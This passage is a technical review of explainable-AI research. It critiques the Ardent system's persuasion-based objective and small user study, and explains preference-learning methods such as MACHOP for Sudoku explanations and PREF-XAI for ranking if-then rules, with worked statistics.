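A calculation that is not in the paper comes close to the results for susceptible patients. Clinicians are right half the time on their own. When they are wrong, the model is right 90% of the time. If the effective explanation always persuades clinicians to accept the model's right answer, and they never give up a right answer of their own, their accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%. Random selection finds the effective explanation half the time, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 72.5%, slightly less than the reported 75%.

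This count assumes that the effective explanation never fails, but a propensity of 10 raises an undecided clinician's belief only to 0.91. If the explanation persuades clinicians 91% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.91, or about 91%. The reported 95% therefore fits the published belief model less well than it fits a simulation in which persuasion always works.

The simulation does show that Ardent can quickly find an explanation that works. In a larger version with three kinds of case, four actions and randomly drawn propensities, it learned more slowly but still soon outperformed random explanations.

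Results from the clinic cannot establish whether this kind of persuasion is safe, because wrong advice never convinces anyone there. No explanation makes clinicians more likely to leave a susceptible patient untreated, and they ignore the model's advice about the usually healthy patients, which is no better than chance.

### An objective that counts agreement

Ardent's objective is to maximise how often the person's final action is the one the model proposed. Chan and colleagues describe its goal as performance, but the system never receives information about whether a decision was right.

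Agreement with the model is a good substitute for accuracy only where the model is usually right when it and the clinician disagree. If the simulated clinicians and model make mistakes independently, the model is right in 90% of their disagreements about susceptible patients, but in only 10% of those about usually healthy patients. More persuasion would then raise accuracy for susceptible patients and lower it for usually healthy ones, but the objective rewards persuasion equally in both groups.

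Suppose someone adds an explainer that convinces the clinicians every time, and the two groups of patients are equally large. The clinicians would then always agree with the model, compared with 72.5% of the time under the best explanations in the original simulation. But their accuracy would fall from 92.5% to 70%, the same as without help. Ardent's objective would still favour the new explainer. The system also estimates a separate propensity for each action, so it would learn which explanation is most likely to convince a clinician to treat a healthy patient.

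Steering means moving a person's decision towards a chosen answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Chan and colleagues criticise commercial recommender systems for steering people. They argue that such systems in effect assume the machine's choice is always better, and that this is highly undesirable when people have something to contribute. Ardent can use different kinds of argument from these systems, but its objective has the same form as theirs.

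*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) describes a later system, X-Selector, which predicts what a user will decide after seeing each possible combination of explanations. It then shows the combination that should bring the decision closest to the AI's suggestion.

### Whether explanations of wrong answers look wrong

To prevent harmful steering, Chan and colleagues ban arbitrary arguments and rely on explanations of wrong answers looking wrong. In their belief model, wrong answers should have low propensities under every explainer, so no order of explanations could make them convincing.

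The experiments in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) support the ban. Language models explained predictions to people, more persuasively in some cases than in others. The explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and people's average accuracy did not meaningfully improve. People who saw only the predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart without an explanation.

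In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written reasons improved decisions slightly, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the reasons' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with written reasons and 40.0% without them. The researchers warn against concluding that the reasons helped people tell good advice from bad.

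Explainability methods have a similar problem. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four of them in 19 small studies with 950 participants in total. In one task, people saw a model's prediction about a photograph of a bird, together with an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 66% to 76% of the right predictions, depending on the method, but also 54% to 67% of the wrong ones. The explanations of wrong predictions were somewhat less convincing, but the gap between the two rates was only 3 percentage points for one method and at most 20 for the others.

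In a harder task, participants saw four possible answers, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct answer. With heat maps from a common method called GradCAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model's answer was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would have given 25%.

These studies were deliberately hard. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the birds and chose a subject few participants knew, so people had to judge the explanations without relying on what they already knew. A radiologist, by contrast, can compare a heat map with what they know about lungs. The results therefore show how little the explanations revealed by themselves, and probably understate what an expert could do with them. The methods are also several years old, but so are the ones Ardent used.

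A person who can keep asking different explainers also has more chances to be convinced of a wrong answer. If each of five explainers independently has a 20% chance of making a particular wrong answer look plausible, a person who looks at all five has a 67% chance of seeing at least one explanation that does so. Real explainers overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Ardent increases this risk if it learns to show the most convincing explainers first.

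Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that Ardent implicitly assumes that either the person or the model is right. With only two possible answers, this is always true when they disagree. With ten, the person may say "cat" and the model "frog" when the picture shows a deer. Ardent would still choose explanations to convince the person that it's a frog, and convincing them would count as a success even though it replaced one mistake with another. Ardent also does nothing about cases where the person and the model agree on a wrong answer. In the simulated clinic, such cases account for the last 5% of mistakes about susceptible patients, which no choice of explanation could correct.

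### Trust and prediction as feedback signals

Two earlier systems for choosing explanations needed more feedback from people than Ardent. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) trained a neural network on the records of 30,389 heart-failure patients to predict who would die within a year. Their system then showed doctors different selections of evidence about the network, such as its accuracy, a description of its training or a simplified decision tree. The doctors rated their confidence in the network from 1 to 5, and the system used the upper confidence bound method to look for the selection with the highest ratings.

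Fourteen doctors took part, and 30 machine-learning experts tried to predict the confidence of an average doctor. The experts expected doctors to be most confident after seeing everything except the description of how the network was trained, but four other selections produced higher confidence. The longest selection produced lower confidence than some shorter ones, so more evidence did not always increase trust. Lahav and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few doctors, these differences were not statistically reliable.

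Trust can be a poor guide to accuracy. The doctors became much more confident when they could change a patient's details and watch the predicted risk change. Finding out whether the patient had survived made little difference to their confidence, although this was direct evidence of whether the prediction was right. A system that maximised trust would favour the interactive tool, even if the doctors learned more about the network's mistakes from the outcomes.

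In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020) measured simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output. Their 488 online participants learned how a model told apart two similar Japanese characters. In each of five rounds, they saw an explanation, rated their satisfaction with it and predicted the model's answers for 12 images. The model was wrong about half of these images, so participants had to anticipate its mistakes to get a high score, rather than just recognise the characters.

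Yeung and colleagues used fixed rules in their experiments, although Chan and colleagues describe the system as using Q-learning, a method that learns from experience which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Yeung and colleagues describe their general framework in those terms. In the experiments, the system chose an explanation of the type of case that the participant had predicted worst in the previous round. In one version, it also chose whichever of two explainers the participant had found more satisfying. Simulatability was consistently higher than with random explanations in two of the three experiments, including the one that used both explainers. The rule made little difference in the experiment that used only heat maps. Results varied widely between participants.

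Simulatability is closer than trust to what a person needs to catch mistakes, because it requires some knowledge of how the model behaves. But someone can predict that a model will answer "frog" without knowing whether the picture shows a frog. Chan and colleagues argue that trust and simulatability may not show which explanations most improve performance. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives their argument some experimental support. According to a summary by Spillner and colleagues, neither people's opinions of a system nor their results on substitute tasks predicted how well they performed on real decisions.

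Ardent learns from a real decision, but a person's agreement with the model is also a proxy for accuracy. Chan and colleagues therefore had to test Ardent on people, using pictures with known correct labels, to find out whether learning from agreement makes people more accurate.

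## Ardent's user study and what it can show

Chan and colleagues asked 32 volunteers from their own institution to label pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, frog and truck. Most of its 10,000 test pictures are easy for both people and neural networks, so the researchers chose 70, favouring ones that people struggle with and ones that networks often get wrong. The model was right on exactly half of these. A hard selection makes sense because Ardent is only useful when the person and the model disagree, but the resulting accuracy figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary photographs.

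Participants gave an initial answer, saw the model's answer, clicked through explanations for as long as they wanted and then made a final decision. Five explainers covered three styles:

- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT highlight features. Both give each part of the picture a share of the credit for the model's output, but they calculate the shares differently.
- SimplEx and the nearest-neighbour explainer that found the frog show similar examples. SimplEx shows several training pictures that together approximate the model's internal representation of the new one.
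- Occlusion maps are the counterfactual explainer, which covers part of the picture.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first saw explanations in the order Ardent chose, and the second saw them in random order. The third saw only the explainer they had picked as their favourite from an example at the start.

| Who decides | Accuracy, with 95% confidence interval | Pictures right out of 70 |
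|---|---|---|
| Person alone (initial answers, all arms) | 72.5 ± 6.2% | 50.8 |
| Model alone | 50.0% | 35.0 |
| Person with random order | 76.1 ± 3.8% | 53.3 |
| Person with stated favourite only | 75.7 ± 4.0% | 53.0 |
| Person with Ardent | 83.4 ± 5.0% | 58.4 |

Ardent's users got about 5 more pictures right than people who saw the explanations in random order. Their net gain over the average initial answers was 7 to 8 pictures. They looked at 31.4% fewer explanations than the random-order group. Both groups viewed fewer explanations over time. Chan and colleagues attribute the decline in the random-order group, where nothing about the presentation changed, to fatigue.

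Ardent's average accuracy includes its early rounds, when it had little data about the person. If it did no better than random order on the first 20 pictures, its overall advantage of 7 percentage points would mean an advantage of about 10 points on the other 50. The paper doesn't report accuracy at different stages, which would be a good check on whether learning caused the gain.

### A gain from a worse adviser

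The model was 22.5 percentage points less accurate than the participants. By the accuracy formula, switching to its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong would have lowered their score. At a switching rate of 40%, they would have lost 0.4 × 22.5 = 9 percentage points. So if people only ever chose between their own answer and the model's, any gain means that they switched more often when the model was right.

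This is the study's best evidence for Ardent. Although the system rewards agreement with the model, here it apparently didn't lead people to follow a model that gave bad advice.

The size of the gain is harder to explain. If the person and the model make mistakes independently, the person alone is right on about 25 of the 70 pictures and the model alone on about 10. To gain 7.6 pictures, people must accept at least 79% of the model's useful corrections. Even if they accept every one, they can give up at most 8% of their own right answers. People in the bird experiment who saw no explanation switched to right advice 41.1% of the time and gave up 11.2% of their right answers. The same rates on these pictures would add only 1.6 percentage points.

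The requirement is weaker if the person's and the model's mistakes overlap less. If they were never both wrong, accepting 40% of the useful corrections would be enough. But a blurry picture is probably hard for both, which would increase the overlap and make the requirement stricter. With ten categories, people could also have found a right answer that neither they nor the model had first proposed, perhaps just by looking again. That could explain part of the improvement over the initial answers, but people in all three arms could take a second look.

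### Whether Ardent caused the difference

A simpler possibility is that the people in Ardent's arm were better at the task from the start. The 72.5% figure pools the initial answers of all 32 participants, so it doesn't show each arm's initial accuracy. Random assignment makes the arms equal on average over many experiments, but with only about eleven people in each arm, a single experiment can easily be unbalanced.

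The printed interval suggests that chance differences between the groups at the start are a serious problem. An interval of ± 6.2 points from 32 people implies that individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 or 18 points. With that much variation, two groups of eleven would start at least 7.3 points apart, in either direction, about a third of the time. If Ardent's group had started at 78% accuracy, its members would have needed to accept only about half of the model's useful corrections to reach their reported accuracy, assuming their mistakes were independent of the model's. That is much closer to what other experiments find.

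Oddly, the final scores vary much less. The intervals for the three arms imply standard deviations of roughly 6 to 8 points. Advice may have helped the weakest participants most, or the intervals may measure variation between pictures rather than between people. The paper doesn't explain how the intervals were calculated. Since everyone gave initial answers, the researchers could settle much of this by reporting initial accuracy for each arm or comparing how much each person improved.

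A smaller problem is that Chan and colleagues report p < 0.01 from "a standard test" that they don't name, and the printed half-widths suggest a higher p-value. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the arms had the same true average. Dividing the half-widths by 1.96 gives standard errors of about 2.6 points for Ardent and 1.9 for random order, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.6² + 1.9²) ≈ 3.2 points. The observed difference of 7.3 points is about 2.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value near 0.02.

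Comparing Ardent with the pooled initial answers gives a p-value below 0.01, but some of those answers came from Ardent's own users, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order. Counting every answer as independent would give an even smaller p-value, about 0.0003, but this would be a mistake because answers from the same person tend to be alike, and so do answers to the same picture.

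*The explanation makes sense* (2026) describes an experiment with a better approach, in which people classified news articles with a language model's help. Participants changed 37 decisions after detailed explanations and 14 after brief ones. The statistical model gave each participant and article its own baseline, so that a few easily persuaded people or confusing articles would not distort the comparison. With only 51 changes, the researchers still called the estimates preliminary and asked for a larger replication.

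Participants in the favourite arm saw only one explainer, while the others could see several. The favourite and Ardent arms therefore differed in both how the explainer was chosen and how many explanations were available, so comparing them can't establish that people are bad at choosing explanations for themselves. Participants who saw explainers in random order had almost the same accuracy as those who saw only their stated favourite, which suggests that access to more explainers didn't help much by itself.

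No arm of the study gave everyone the same good order of explanations. If most people find similar examples convincing, Ardent could have done well just by learning to show those first. To find out whether personalising the order matters, researchers could show each person an order learned from someone else.

*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) makes a similar comparison for explanations of recommendations. Its 122 participants answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order was based on how they had interpreted earlier explanations. They answered 66.0% correctly with a donor's order, 63.9% with a population order and 73.0% with an order that a language model generated from a profile. This is good evidence that a personal order can help people understand explanations. The study doesn't test whether they make better decisions, and it isn't a replication of Ardent.

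No one appears to have replicated the study. Chan and colleagues presented it at a 2023 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and there seems to be no later version with more participants.

### How many people a better test would need

The number of participants depends on how large a gain the researchers want to detect and how much people differ. For two equally large arms, a common approximation is:

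n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here n is the number of people per arm, σ is the standard deviation of individual accuracy, and d is the true gain. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists.

A gain of 5 points would be useful in practice, and it is somewhat smaller than the gain in Ardent's study. The final scores in that study suggest a standard deviation of about 7 points, so detecting a 5-point gain would take n = 2 × 7.84 × 49 / 25, or 31 people per arm. If the standard deviation were 11 points, it would take 76. With eleven people per arm, the chance of detecting a 5-point gain is a little under 40% if the standard deviation is 7 points and 19% if it is 11.

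The 11-point figure comes from *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which introduces open-source software for running such experiments and describes a trial with 371 people. Each condition had about 30 people, and accuracy had a standard error of about 2 points, so the standard deviation between individuals was roughly 2 × √30 ≈ 11 points. Each person judged only 20 cases, and with a 50% chance of being right on each, luck alone would produce that much variation. With 70 cases and 80% accuracy, luck would produce less than 5 points. Researchers can therefore use fewer participants if each one judges more cases, up to the point where people get tired.

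Small experiments also overestimate the effects they detect. With eleven people per arm and a standard deviation of 7 points, an observed gain must be at least about 6 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 5 points, every significant gain would be an overestimate. Ardent's estimate of 7.3 points may be accurate, but a follow-up study should plan for a smaller gain.

The study should also use more than one task. Participants in the *OpenHEXAI* trial judged either credit risk or whether released prisoners would reoffend. On credit risk, people who saw features highlighted by an explainer called SHAP were right 75.8% of the time, against 62.4% for people who saw only the model's prediction. On reoffending, the figures were 57.0% and 54.5%. The researchers calculated that comparing all six of their conditions would take 154 people for the first task and 22,395 for the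 second. The second number looks too high, since the published averages and standard errors imply something closer to 400, but that is still more than twice as many people as the first task needs.

Ardent's sample was small, though not unusual for the field. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. In 68.2% of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and those papers didn't tend to have larger samples. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and 21 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer.

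A larger sample matters even more when researchers analyze right and wrong advice separately. Cohen and colleagues did this for the 27 people who solved their visual puzzles. When an explanation was added, accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the model was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. The odds ratio comparing the two effects had a confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.86, where 1 means no difference. The data are therefore compatible with explanations being considerably more helpful when the model is right, or considerably more helpful when it is wrong. Chan and colleagues don't report this breakdown, and with eleven people per arm it would probably have been just as uncertain.

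### How much an explanation could help at best

An experiment can also find no benefit because there was little room for one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating this room before testing explanations on people. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each true answer, and who always chooses the action with the highest expected score. The best average score this decision-maker can reach with evidence V is:

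R_V = average over v of [max over a of E(u(a, s) | v)]

In this formula, v is the evidence in a case, a is an action, s is the true answer, u is the score, and E is the expected value given the evidence. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, R_V is the best possible accuracy.

Suppose half of a set of pictures show cats and half show frogs. Without looking, the ideal decision-maker is right 50% of the time. If people are right 70% of the time for both animals, a decision-maker who sees only their answers also reaches 70%. Suppose the pictures themselves contain enough detail for 90%. Guo and colleagues then distinguish three quantities:

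- The theoretic value is 90 − 50 = 40 points, the most that anyone could gain from using the pictures perfectly.
- The human-complementary value is 90 − 70 = 20 points, the part that people's own answers don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is the difference an explanation actually makes in an experiment. If accuracy is 74% with the model's answer alone and 78% with an explanation as well, this value is 4 points.

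The same method can estimate what an explanation adds on its own to a person's answer. Suppose an explanation points to the right animal 80% of the time for each animal, and its mistakes are independent of the person's. The ideal decision-maker would follow the explanation whenever it disagreed with the person and reach 80%, a gain of 10 points. But an explanation that is right 65% of the time adds nothing, because when the two disagree, the person is more likely to be right.

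Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the model's answer. The explainer uses only those two things, so its output adds no new information about the true answer. Real people benefit only because they fail to notice or use everything in front of them. For instance, a similar example might help someone recognise a frog's shape in a blurry image, although the shape was visible all along.

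In the first of two older experiments they reanalyzed, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Explanations that highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points, and those that showed similar examples raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, with a confidence interval that overlaps the other two, so much of the benefit may have depended little on which words were highlighted.

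The second experiment, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, used beer and book reviews. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. The measured effects of the explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this result before the experiment began.

The predictions are only as good as the estimate of the ideal score. If every review is unique, a computer can memorise the right answers and appear perfect, so the researchers first group similar cases, and the result depends partly on how they group them. They also had to recreate the explanations for the hotel reviews, because the original data didn't include the ones participants saw.

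People probably had a lot of room to improve on Ardent's pictures. They started at 72.5% accuracy, so if an ideal viewer could label all 70 pictures correctly, the largest possible gain was 27.5 points. The improvement with Ardent would be about 40% of that, and the improvement with random order 13%. A pilot study without explanations could give a better estimate of the largest possible gain and would also show which pictures the model gets right and people get wrong.

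### What participants need to know

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, object that experimenters often conclude that people made bad decisions without having given them enough information to work out a good one. Participants need to know the possible answers, the available actions and how the experimenters will score their choices. They also need something, such as the model's track record or a set of solved examples, from which to judge how likely each answer is given the evidence.

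Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. In 25, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to reward participants. A participant may then do well by the rule they were told about and still look irrational in the analysis.

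If the decision problem is properly specified, researchers can ask why people fall short of the best possible score. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four reasons. People may start with wrong expectations, misread the evidence, give it the wrong weight, or choose badly given what they believe. An Ardent user who rejects a right answer might think the model is usually wrong, or might not understand the heat map. The decision is the same in both cases, but a user with the first problem needs information about the model, while a user with the second needs a different explainer.

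Ardent's instructions told participants that the researchers would record their accuracy and response time, but not how often the model was right. It was right half the time, but participants who assumed it was highly accurate had reason to follow it. The study therefore can't show that a participant who accepted wrong advice was being unreasonable. Hullman and colleagues, who raise this objection, accept that a properly randomised experiment can still show which condition produces more right answers. So the objection doesn't affect the comparison between Ardent and random order, whose main weaknesses are the small study arms and the unreported starting points.

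## Asking people to compare explanations: Sudoku steps and decision rules

Ardent infers which explanations were convincing from only the person's final decision in each case. A more direct method is to show people explanations and ask which they prefer. They can answer many such questions in a few minutes, without waiting for a case in which they disagree with the model.

Two recent systems ask people to compare explanations. MACHOP learns from pairwise comparisons, and PREF-XAI learns from a ranking. Both represent each explanation as a list of measurable features and estimate how much each feature matters to the person, so they can also rank explanations the person has never seen.

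### Two ways to explain a 6

In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) built MACHOP mainly for Sudoku. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9. An explanation step derives one new digit from digits already in the grid (facts) and some of the row, column and block rules (constraints). To check a step, a computer assumes that the new digit is wrong and looks for a contradiction. If removing any one fact or constraint makes the contradiction disappear, the step contains nothing superfluous.

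The same digit can have many such explanations. In the paper's example, a cell in the bottom right block must contain a 6, and there are two ways to see why:

- The other eight cells of its block already contain the other eight digits. This explanation uses 8 facts and 1 constraint.
- Its row needs a 6, which cannot go anywhere else. Two of the other cells in the row are full, and the remaining six belong to two blocks that already have a 6. This explanation uses 4 facts and 3 constraints.

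Foschini and colleagues consider the block explanation easier to follow than the row explanation, since the player only has to look at one block and find the missing digit. But a common default is to show the explanation with the fewest facts and constraints, which here is the row explanation, with 7 to the block explanation's 9.

### One answer, one update

MACHOP, short for "Multi-Armed CHOice Perceptron", gives each explanation a cost, which is a weighted sum of its features:

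cost = w_1 × φ_1 + w_2 × φ_2 + … + w_p × φ_p

Here φ_i is the count of feature i, and w_i is how much each extra unit of it bothers the person. A lower cost means a better explanation. The full Sudoku version has 12 features and, for instance, counts constraints on the cell's own row separately from constraints on other rows. The example uses only four: facts, block constraints, row constraints and column constraints.

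After each choice, the system corrects the weights with a rule adapted from the perceptron, one of the earliest learning algorithms:

new w_i = old w_i + η × (φ_i of the rejected explanation − φ_i of the chosen one)

The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. A feature's weight rises if the rejected explanation had more of it, and falls if the chosen one did. Before the update, MACHOP divides each feature by the larger of its two values in the pair. The table shows what happens if all weights start at 1, the person chooses the block explanation, and η is 0.5, the rate the researchers used for MACHOP on Sudoku.

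| Feature | Block explanation (chosen) | Row explanation (rejected) | Rescaled values | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 8 | 4 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Block constraints | 1 | 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 |
| Row constraints | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Column constraints | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the original counts give the block explanation a cost of 9 and the row explanation a cost of 7. With the new weights, the costs are 7.25 and 7, so the row explanation still has a slightly lower cost. A second answer of the same kind would change the weights for facts, block constraints and row constraints to 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The costs would then be 5.5 and 7, and the system would choose the block explanation.

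Rescaling matters because facts far outnumber constraints. Without it, the first answer would have changed the weight for facts from 1 to −1, and the system would have searched for explanations with as many facts as possible. A more standard method divides each feature by an estimate of its largest possible value. It did badly in the researchers' simulations, probably because the estimate was usually far too high, which made the scaled features very small.

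### Which pair to show

The first explanation in each pair is the one with the lowest cost under the current weights. The second should also have a low cost but differ from the first, so that the person's choice is informative. An earlier method, the Choice Perceptron, emphasizes this difference less as the questions go on. After a few rounds, the second explanation is often just the one with the next-lowest cost, and the first is at least as good on every feature. If one explanation uses 8 facts and 1 block constraint and the other uses 8 facts and 2 block constraints, almost everyone will choose the first, and the choice gives no information about how the person trades facts against constraints. MACHOP therefore requires the second explanation to be strictly better than the first on at least one feature.

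It also directs attention to features that it has rarely tested. When MACHOP measures how different two explanations are, it multiplies the difference in each feature by

u_i = q_i + 2 × √(ln(n) / N_i)

where n is the number of pairs so far, N_i is the number of pairs that differed in feature i, and q_i is the share of those in which the person chose the explanation with less of it. This is an upper confidence bound, applied to features instead of whole explanations. Suppose that after 20 questions, 16 pairs have differed in row constraints, and the person chose the explanation with fewer of them 12 times. The multiplier for row constraints is 0.75 + 0.87 = 1.62. If only 2 pairs have differed in column constraints, with one choice each way, their multiplier is 0.5 + 2.45 = 2.95. The next pair is then more likely to differ in column constraints. The multipliers only affect which questions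 the system asks, and the weights still change only through the person's answers.

### Simulated users and thirty real ones

Foschini and colleagues first tested MACHOP on artificial users with randomly drawn weights, the largest of which could be 10,000 times the smallest. These users sometimes expressed no preference, especially between explanations of similar cost, and had a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer. After 100 questions, the researchers used the users' true weights to measure relative regret, which is the difference between the cost of the system's explanation and the lowest available cost, divided by that lowest cost. On Sudoku, average regret was 2.0 for the older Choice Perceptron and 0.4 for MACHOP, which means that their explanations had, on average, 3 times and 1.4 times the lowest cost, respectively.

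The researchers also used logic-grid puzzles, in which the player uses clues to work out, for example, which ghost haunts which house. Average regret was 3.8 with the Choice Perceptron and 0.9 with MACHOP, but the medians were closer, at 0.88 and 0.58. Much of MACHOP's advantage on these puzzles comes from avoiding occasional very high regret. The worst result was 27.4 for the Choice Perceptron and 3.8 for MACHOP, although the Choice Perceptron's best quarter of results was better than MACHOP's.

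Thirty people then answered up to 50 questions about Sudoku explanations with each method. After 10, 30 and 50 questions, the researchers asked each person to choose between a learned explanation and the smallest one at each of the 56 steps of a new puzzle. They tested the Choice Perceptron against the smallest explanation in the same way.

| Questions answered | MACHOP's explanation chosen | Smallest explanation chosen over MACHOP's | No preference between these two | Choice Perceptron's explanation chosen over the smallest |
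|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 22.6% | 16.2% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 18.5% | 44.8% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 38.8% |

After 10 questions, people liked the learned explanations less than the default, so stopping too early can be worse than asking no questions at all. Nearly all the improvement came between questions 10 and 30. The Choice Perceptron got slightly worse after question 30, which the researchers attribute to its questions often involving very similar explanations.

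Each person labelled about 400 pairs, most of them for the evaluation, in 45 to 90 minutes. At roughly 7 to 13 seconds per pair, the 30 questions that MACHOP needed would take between three and a half and seven minutes. MACHOP computed each new pair in only 1 to 3 seconds on average. Answering 30 questions is reasonable for someone who will use the system every day, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with a single puzzle.

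After 50 questions, how often each person chose MACHOP's explanations ranged from 44.6% to 92.9% of the time. Like the test of Ardent, the study doesn't show whether personalising matters, because nobody saw explanations chosen with weights learned from other people.

### Ranking if-then rules

The explanations in *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) are rules such as "if income is low and debt is high, then the application is risky". The system extracts them from a neural network's answers on its training data and keeps only rules that match those answers without exception. For a new case, it collects every rule that applies and leads to the network's answer. There can be too many to read, so the person ranks a few and the system ranks the rest.

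Each rule's score is again a weighted sum, but here a higher score is better. The score includes the weight of every feature the rule mentions, such as income or debt. It rises with support, the share of all cases that fit both the rule's conditions and its conclusion. It also rises with confirmation, which is how much more common the conditions are among cases with that conclusion than among other cases. The score falls as the rule gets longer. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1.

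To find the weights, the system solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It looks for weights that reproduce the person's ranking and make the smallest gap between neighbouring rules as large as possible. A simplified example, which ignores support, confirmation and length, shows how this works. Suppose someone ranks three rules about a loan, and i, d and h are the weights for income, debt and credit history:

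1. The rule about income and debt scores i + d.
2. The rule about income and credit history scores i + h.
3. The rule about debt and credit history scores d + h.

The first rule beats the second only if d is greater than h, and the second beats the third only if i is greater than d. The linear program makes both gaps equal to 1/3 by setting i = 2/3, d = 1/3 and h = 0. The three rules then score 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

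But the person never indicated that credit history was worthless. The weights 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 also reproduce their ranking, and the two sets of weights can rank a new rule differently. A rule that mentions only income scores 2/3 under the first set, above the third rule's 1/3. Under the second set it scores 0.4, below the third rule's 0.6.

Greco and colleagues therefore also try hit-and-run sampling, which samples from all the weights that fit. It starts from one set that fits, picks a random direction, jumps to a random point in that direction that still fits, and repeats. The researchers collect 10,000 sets of weights and average them. In the example, the average would be close to 0.61 for income, 0.28 for debt and 0.11 for credit history, and the income rule would beat the third rule under 75% of the weights that fit. The system would still rank the income rule above the third, but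 it would now give credit history some weight.

The paper's experiments used only simulated preferences. The researchers took data on customers leaving a bank, customers leaving a telephone company, and applicants for home-equity credit. For each simulated user, they drew random weights, applied their own scoring formula, and ranked a random selection of rules without error. The experiments therefore test whether the method can recover preferences that have exactly the form it assumes.

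Under these conditions, the system's top five rules usually overlapped heavily with the user's true top five. Averaging the sampled weights generally recovered the user's preferences slightly better than the linear program alone. The system also found good rules that the user had not ranked. With averaged weights, it placed an average of 4.6 new rules above the user's highest-ranked rule in the telephone data and 1.3 in the bank data. Accuracy improved with longer rankings up to about 12 to 14 rules, but the researchers recommend 7 to 12 to limit the user's effort. Real people may be harder to model. If no weighted sum reproduces someone's ranking, the linear program cannot find weights with a positive gap, so either the person would have to revise the ranking or the researchers would have to allow for errors.

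Even when the system ranks rules well, its weights may misrepresent what the person values. In a small demonstration with tumour data, the artificial user's weights were 0.114 for support and 0.003 for confirmation, but the linear program gave support no weight and confirmation 0.180. Rules with high support also tended to have high confirmation, so the mistake barely affected the ranking. The learned order of 15 rules differed from the true order in 3 of 105 pairs. (The paper reports a Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, of 0.41, but the rankings it prints imply 0.94.) However, the user had already ranked 10 of the 15 rules, which settled 45 of the 105 pairs.

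In *AlignXAI*, Amare uses pairwise choices to train a ranking support vector machine, which looks for weights that rank each chosen explanation above the rejected one by a clear margin. Simulated users again made the choices, and most of the improvement came within the first 10 to 20 comparisons per training case.

### Pairs or rankings

Ranking ten rules gives the same information as answering 45 pairwise questions, but takes longer than answering one. In the experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues, 50 people spent one minute comparing job offers with each method, following preferences the researchers had described. They answered about 15 pairwise questions a minute, or added 8 to 10 items a minute to a ranking. So placing a new item in a ranking took somewhat less than twice as long as choosing between two items.

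Rankings give more information than pairwise comparisons, but the two methods performed about equally well with real people. Ranking had found better options in separate simulations with artificial options and preferences. Participants were slightly more likely to say that ranking took too much effort, and they more often felt that the system understood them when they compared pairs. Ranking was still the most popular method, perhaps because people could see and correct their earlier choices. Two traffic planners in Amsterdam who used the system to choose settings for real junctions also preferred ranking. They arrived at the same plan when they ranked the options but at different plans when they compared pairs.

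Other experiments show a similar trade-off between speed and effort. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), people took longer over each list than over each pair, but did not spend more time per item. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared video clips and expressed more preferences in the same time when they could work with whole groups of clips. Nine felt more in control with this interface, but the experts also found it more demanding.

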